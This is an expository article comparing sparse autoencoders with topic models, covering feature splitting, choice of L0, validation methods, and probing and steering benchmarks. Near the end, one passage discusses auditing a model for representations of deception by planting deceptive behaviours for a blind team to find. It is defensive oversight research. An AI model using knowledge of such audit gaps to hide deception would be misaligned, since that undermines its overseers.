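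The missing features are not very surprising, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. The decompositions are harder to dismiss, because if the Einstein feature consists of more general features, the larger SAE has learned useful combinations rather than smaller building blocks.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* instead explains such combinations as "molecules" that an SAE learns when its width or L0 is too low, and that should split into separate features when both are high enough. At width 4,096, one feature fired on the verb "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. At width 131,072, these had separate features. The median cosine similarity between the directions for words beginning with "a" also fell, from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. The number of active features doubled between those two SAEs, so the change can't be attributed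 to width alone.

These results don't refute Leask and colleagues' findings, because the newer experiments used embeddings of whole texts, while Leask and colleagues studied language models' internal activations. A network might also store Einstein partly along the direction for scientists, in which case the decomposition would be real at any width. Running the second-SAE test on SAEs with much higher L0 would help distinguish the two explanations.

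### Choosing L0

The pets example shows how L0 can produce wrong features. With two features and only one allowed to be active at a time, the SAE has a unique perfect solution that every run would find, but both features in it combine concepts that the network keeps separate.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) conclude in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. An SAE mixes correlated features when L0 is too low, because this improves its reconstruction, and it also finds solutions that mix features when L0 is too high.

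Song and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both found that TopK SAEs agreed most between runs at the lowest L0 they tried, so choosing L0 by agreement would favour low values. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, that would also favour dictionaries of combined features.

To find the correct L0, they measure how similar the decoder directions are to one another, because mixing makes features share components. In the pets example, the two combined directions have a cosine of 0.5, and the separate ones have a cosine of 0. The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and picks the value that gives the least similar directions.

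That is essentially the rule of Cao and colleagues, applied to L0 instead of $K$. It shares that rule's main assumption, that correct components have little in common. This assumption fails for the invented newspaper, where choosing the number of topics by least similarity gave two because British and American politics share vocabulary. It also fails in a language model wherever related concepts have similar directions, as neighbouring days of the week seem to.

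The problem is probably milder for SAEs because they have far more pairs to average over. Four topics make only six pairs, so two similar topics can dominate the average. A dictionary of 16,384 features makes 134 million pairs, and nearly all of them are unrelated. But when an SAE has more features than dimensions, the similarity can't reach zero. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine can't fall below 0.035, and random directions already score 0.036. The useful signal is therefore a small rise above that floor, and scores from SAEs of different widths are hard to compare.

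Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that their diagnostic finds the right L0 in simulations and roughly coincides with the best sparse probing scores in real language models. This is stronger evidence than the invented newspaper provides for Cao's rule. Probing held up fairly well in Chanin's audit, so its agreement with the diagnostic is some evidence that the diagnostic works. But a single correct L0 is a simplification. Lubana and colleagues found that activations use more dimensions as a text goes on, so the right number of active features probably differs from token to token.

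### Which features persist as width grows

If a network has a fixed stock of basic features, a wider SAE should keep the good features of a narrower one and add rarer ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* includes a proof of a version of this. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which basic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE of width $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

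$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The proof assumes that the SAE's L0 matches the true number of active features, that its loss is close to the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another. A separate theorem handles general and specific features.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, so quadrupling the width doubles that number. Simulated SAEs recovered far more features.

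The experiments trained TopK SAEs on some 90 million texts, using vectors from two embedding models. A feature counts as persistent if every wider SAE contains a match with a cosine of at least 0.7. The results for Google's Gemini embedding model were:

| Width | Active features | Matched in another seed at the same width | Persistent in all wider SAEs | Persistent when the narrow SAE has 128 active features |
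|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At width 4,096, 72.6 per cent of features also appeared in all five wider SAEs, so splitting leaves many features intact. But the rows are not directly comparable, because a feature at width 512 had to match in eight wider SAEs and one at width 32,768 in only two.

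The cross-seed column helps explain the low figure in the last row. At width 32,768, only 54.5 per cent of features matched in another run of the same width, and 48.5 per cent matched in both wider SAEs. Most of the missing features were thus also missing after a simple retraining, so the extra width may not have caused their loss. Wider SAEs offer more candidates to match, which somewhat favours them in this comparison.

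The fall from 91.8 to 54.5 per cent fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs agree less. Some of the fall may come from L0, which doubled between the last two rows. The number of matched features still rose, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. A wider dictionary contains more repeatable features along with many more unrepeatable ones, so a falling percentage alone is a poor reason to prefer a narrow SAE.

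Changing L0, the number of active features, could alter the learned features more than changing the seed. At width 512, only 76.0 per cent of the features in an SAE with an L0 of 32 had a match in one with an L0 of 128. At width 32,768, 50.3 per cent had a match when L0 rose from 64 to 128, close to the figure for a new seed. Comparisons of width therefore need a clear rule for setting L0.

Frequent features were more likely to persist. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92 per cent of the time. The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if training learned common patterns more reliably, whether or not they were basic features of the network.

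The experiments also tested how well SAEs recovered known categories, such as continents and countries or biological families and genera. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features did best for both general and specific categories. Some general features, including several for first letters, got worse at moderate widths and improved again at larger widths. For the letter "a", this dip disappeared when all the SAEs had 128 active features, which suggests that the splitting there was caused by too low an L0, not by width.

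### Working without a single right number

One way to avoid relying on a single size is to use a nested dictionary, such as a Matryoshka SAE. In the pets example, its first feature would have to work without the others, so it would stay mostly "pet" even after the SAE added "cat" and "dog". The researcher gets broad and specific features from one run but still has to choose the sizes of the nested parts. Nesting also doesn't ensure correct features. The Matryoshka SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features.

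Description length can be used to choose the number of features by finding which dictionary size describes the data in the fewest bits. One version counts the bits needed to record which features are active, how strongly they fire, and what error remains. Naming 32 active features takes about 266 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 and about 426 bits in one of 131,072. The wider dictionary is therefore better by this measure only if it saves more than 160 bits per input on activation strengths and error. The method gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how precisely the researcher wants to record the activations and the error.

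*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a theorem about a simpler measure, the largest number of active features that any input needs. If the true dictionary describes every input exactly, any smaller dictionary that does the same must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. There would then be a correct pair of values for width and L0. But the theorem assumes that every possible combination of active features occurs in the data, and with 128 of 131,072 features active, there are more than $10^{439}$ combinations.

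Merging features lets researchers choose the number of topics after training. Girrbach and Akata represent each SAE feature by the average embedding of its most probable words, then use K-means to group the features into any number of topics. A researcher can try 50 topics and then 200 without retraining the SAE. Merging can reunite "pet plus cat" with "pet plus dog", but it can't separate concepts that the SAE never separated. The researcher also still has to choose the number of groups, using the same imperfect scores as before.

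Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and Patel and colleagues chose 20 topics this way. A model with 40 topics gave sleep problems, stroke and stem cells a topic each. They judged that these added little to an overview of pandemic research, although a sleep researcher searching the same papers would have wanted the larger model.

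## Testing whether topics and features serve their purpose

The best way to test a model chosen for a task is to use it for that task. Social scientists learned this with topic models because they wanted to use topics as measurements. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether donations from drug companies change what politicians talk about. The researcher finds a topic with top words such as "doctor", "medicine" and "patient", and reports the share of each politician's speech that belongs to it. That number is useful only if the speeches in the topic match its label.

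Several labels can fit one word list. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, give the example of a topic that could reasonably be labelled either "healthcare" or "medical research". The choice of label would change the conclusion about donations in their example, and an intrusion test couldn't show which label is right because the words belong together under both.

### Validating topics as measurements

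Social scientists use three main checks:

- *Hand coding.* People classify a sample of documents without seeing the model's output, and the researcher compares their answers with the topic shares.
- *Outside events.* A topic about floods should grow in the weeks after a flood.
- *Related measures.* Politicians who talk a lot about farming should more often represent farming districts.

Hand coding is the most direct of these checks. The other two can support a wrong label. For example, a pandemic would probably increase talk of both healthcare and medical research, so a rise in a topic during one would fit either label. Social scientists also check whether a model's statistical assumptions suit the data, as Mimno and Blei did when they tested whether a topic's vocabulary stayed the same over time.

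In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) refined Chang and colleagues' intrusion tests and added crowdsourced tests of the researcher's own labels, which they tried on Facebook posts by US senators. They also reviewed practice in their field and found that extensive validation was becoming rarer, or at least that researchers did not report it systematically.

A larger review, *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025), examined 789 topic-model studies published between January 2004 and March 2022 and found no shared standard for validation and no movement toward one. The review can't show how many studies skip validation altogether, because it covered only papers that used a word beginning with "valid" when discussing their topic model.

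Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues recommend qualitative checks and detailed reporting instead of a single standard procedure. This makes sense because a claim about trends needs different evidence from a claim about individual speakers. But without a standard procedure, researchers can pick whichever check their model passes, so they should choose the check before they see the results.

### Applying a topic to new documents

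The ProxAnn test imitates how researchers use topics in practice, by having people work out a category and apply it to new documents. It has three steps:

1. *Label.* A judge reads seven documents from one topic and its top 15 words, then writes a label for the category.
2. *Fit.* The judge sees seven more documents, chosen to cover the range of the topic's shares, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label.
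3. *Rank.* The judge orders the same seven documents from most to least representative.

A good topic should order the documents much as the judge does. Hoyle and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, and $C$ pairs of documents are in the same order for judge and model while $D$ pairs are in the opposite order,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Seven documents make 21 pairs. If judge and model agree on 17 of them and disagree on 4, $\tau$ is $13/21$, or about 0.62.

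They tested eight topics from each of three models on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of US congressional bills. After they removed careless judges, each topic had at least three judges. To check that the task was clear, they built six clusters from Wikipedia's categories. Judges agreed closely on these, with a Krippendorff's $\alpha$ of at least 0.80 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement).

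On Wikipedia, MALLET's LDA topics matched the judges best, followed by the Contextualized Topic Model and BERTopic. Some BERTopic topics correlated negatively with the judges. MALLET also did best in the 2022 comparison with human categories, but the two results are not independent because the ProxAnn test reused fitted models from that study.

The test can also help explain why a topic does badly. When judges disagreed with each other, the topic was often too broad or mixed several themes. When they agreed with each other but not with the model, the model was more likely to have assigned documents poorly. For example, MALLET sometimes assigned a whole document to one topic because no other topic fit better.

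Hoyle and colleagues then had language models do the judges' work. The table shows how closely different ways of scoring topics reproduced the human ranking of topics, again measured by $\tau$:

| Source of the scores | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, fit | Bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
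| One human judge | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

NPMI was not useful for this purpose. The language models did about as well as one person, but one person's ranking poorly predicted everyone else's, especially on the bills. Replacing a panel with a single language model also hides disagreement between judges, which is one of the best signs of a bad topic.

The same procedure would suit SAE features. A judge could describe a feature from some of its examples, then rate how well new passages from across its activation range fit the description. Unlike detection scoring, this would test whether passages that activate the feature more strongly also fit the description better.

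### Finding a known concept

One practical use of SAE features is recognising a concept in a language model's activations. Chanin's audit found that sparse probing is a fairly good way to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether using an SAE has any benefit for someone who needs a classifier.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

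To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered the average test score.

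SAE probes gave no average improvement with very few examples or unbalanced classes. They also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. SAE features might be expected to help more when training data are poor, because a classifier has less to learn if the concepts are already separated.

A change of language can cause this. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

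The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when they could use every token, but fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary methods could too. A researcher who had improved only the SAE probes would have reported a win rate more than twice as high as the one from the equal comparison.

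These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as general-purpose classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real. SAE activations are computed from the original activations, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the originals do. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary probing.

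### Changing what a model writes

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of SAE features. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

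They also tested how well most of the methods detected the same concepts, measured by AUC:

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
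| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, the simplest of the steering directions, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAE features on both tests, but unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples for each concept.

The table also shows that a method can be good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods here for detection and the worst for steering. A good detection result therefore doesn't show that a feature will work for steering.

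Poor descriptions explain some of the SAEs' low scores. Wu and colleagues note that the published descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these descriptions with tags that people gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag whose posts it fired on most reliably, kept the best 50 matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature.

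With these labels, SAE steering on several of the sites came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting was still better. The LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, and the new ones may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The 50 best matches also aren't typical of a whole dictionary. The study shows that SAEs contain some good steering features and that labelled data can help find them, which is more encouraging than AxBench's results but doesn't overturn them.

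### Discovering unknown themes

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that these disappointing results all come from probing and steering, two tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. They argue that SAEs are better for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, because the SAEs provide a long list of specific candidates.

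Their main example comes from their own earlier study of which themes predict how many people engage with a news headline. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

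In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on several other discovery tasks. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each SAE feature's strongest activation in each document. They then compared how often features fired in two collections to list possible differences between them. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other language models did.

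To compare many models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods that relied entirely on language models used 25.3 million and 27.5 million. The differences it proposed were also larger on average when a language-model judge checked them. Much of the reduction in tokens comes from reusing the same activations in every comparison, so the reduction was smaller when there were only two collections.

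Jiang and colleagues also searched 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, another language model, for pairs of features with high NPMI but unrelated descriptions. Prompts with mathematics or lists were associated with "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts to check whether it had learned this habit. It had, and it sometimes used the phrase in answers to programming questions if the question had several parts and mentioned a character. The SAE only helped them decide what to test. The evidence for the habit came from Tulu-3's answers, so it would hold even if the SAE features were badly flawed.

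SAE features can also be useful when the concept is already known. Jiang and colleagues used them to search for texts with a named property, such as a model stuck in a repetitive loop. The SAE generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings, which tended to return texts about loops instead of texts that contained them.

Claims that SAEs help researchers discover patterns in data also need to be tested against baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts more often ended with a space. They later found the same pattern with ordinary logistic regression. A defender of SAEs could reply that the pattern was easier to find the second time because the researchers knew it was there. To settle this, researchers would have to give separate teams different tools and the same unfamiliar dataset,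 then compare what they found.

### Testing a feature by intervention

Researchers can also test a feature by changing it inside the network, which topic models don't allow, and seeing whether the output changes as its description predicts. Jørgensen and Hansen do this by setting a feature's activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuilding the activation vector with the decoder, and adding back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels out and the edited vector is

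$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f ,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's original activation and $d_f$ is its decoder direction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes (ablates) the feature, and setting it high amplifies it.

Amplifying a feature provides evidence that reading examples can't. A feature may fire on legal text only because the legal text in the sample is unusually formal. If amplifying the feature makes the model write about contracts, that supports describing it as a legal feature. If the output only becomes more formal, that description was wrong.

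Peng and colleagues describe work on Anthropic's language models in which a model wrote a couplet with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

An effect on the output is weak evidence by itself, because a large enough push in a random direction will also change what a model writes. The edit may also take the model far from its normal state. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of $\alpha$ from 100 to 575 and call feature steering "controlled damage". Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well with every steering method they tested.

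A convincing test therefore compares the feature with other directions of the same strength. Suppose amplifying a "contract law" feature produces legal text in 40 of 100 answers:

| Direction added | Answers with legal text | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | 40 | The direction can produce legal text |
| Random directions | 2 | The effect is specific to some directions |
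| An unrelated feature | 3 | The effect does not come from SAE features in general |
| Difference in means for legal text | 45 | The SAE's direction is not the only one that works |

These numbers are invented, but the difficulty in the last row is real. A successful intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that the direction is one of the network's own units. In AxBench, difference in means steered better than SAE features. On one layer of Gemma, SAEs with decoder directions held close to random starting points did as well at causal editing as fully trained ones.

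Amplifying a feature tests whether its direction can produce a behaviour, even if the network normally produces that behaviour in some other way. Ablation is needed to test whether the behaviour depends on the feature. If the behaviour persists after ablation, the result is hard to interpret because other features may carry the same information.

### Whether an unstable feature can still be used

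An unstable feature can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Two invented cases show the difference.

In the first, a researcher runs one SAE over letters to a city council. A feature described as "apologises for complaining" fires more often on letters sent after the council introduced an online form. When the researcher trains the SAE again, no feature in the new SAE matches the original one.

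The researcher can still test the idea by hand. This means defining an apology, drawing 200 new letters from each period, and giving them to two coders who know neither the dates nor the feature's activations. If the coders agree well and find apologies in 30 of the earlier letters and 58 of the later ones, the share rises from 15 to 29 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 22).

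The finding now depends on the coders' work, so it doesn't matter that the feature disappeared. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can catch an unreliable feature when they test the hypothesis it suggested. New letters are essential for this test, though, because in a search through 60,000 features, about 3,000 would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance even if nothing had changed between the two periods.

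The researcher would need more evidence before using the feature's activations alone to count apologies in another 100,000 letters. The feature would then be a measuring instrument, so the researcher would have to check its accuracy against hand coding. The feature still wouldn't have to reappear in other runs, as long as the researcher kept using the same SAE.

In the second case, a company searches an SAE's dictionary for features related to deceiving users and finds none. It concludes that its model has no representation of deception. This argument works only if the dictionary lists everything the model represents, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

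- Another run might contain the missing feature, since many of the features in Paulo and Belrose's comparison appeared in only one of nine runs.
- A feature can be silent on some forms of a concept, as the "living room" feature was in French.
- The list of descriptions may itself be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 features. They suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, had removed many harmful features. A safety researcher would most want to see exactly those.

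Training more SAEs could not prove that the list was complete, because every run might miss the same rare feature. The company could instead measure how often its search fails. It could train deceptive behaviours into copies of the model and have a separate team look for them without knowing what they were. Even if the team found all 20 of 20 planted behaviours, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result would also apply only to behaviours similar to the planted ones.

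Researchers can also describe a language model's own neurons, without a trained dictionary. Peng and colleagues mention several studies that did this, but say that SAE features are easier to explain accurately.

Neurons are part of the language model, so they don't change when a researcher picks a new seed for an interpretability tool. Using neurons instead of SAE features would remove the instability that comes from retraining SAEs. Researchers would still have to check that a neuron's description is accurate and that changing the neuron has the predicted effect.
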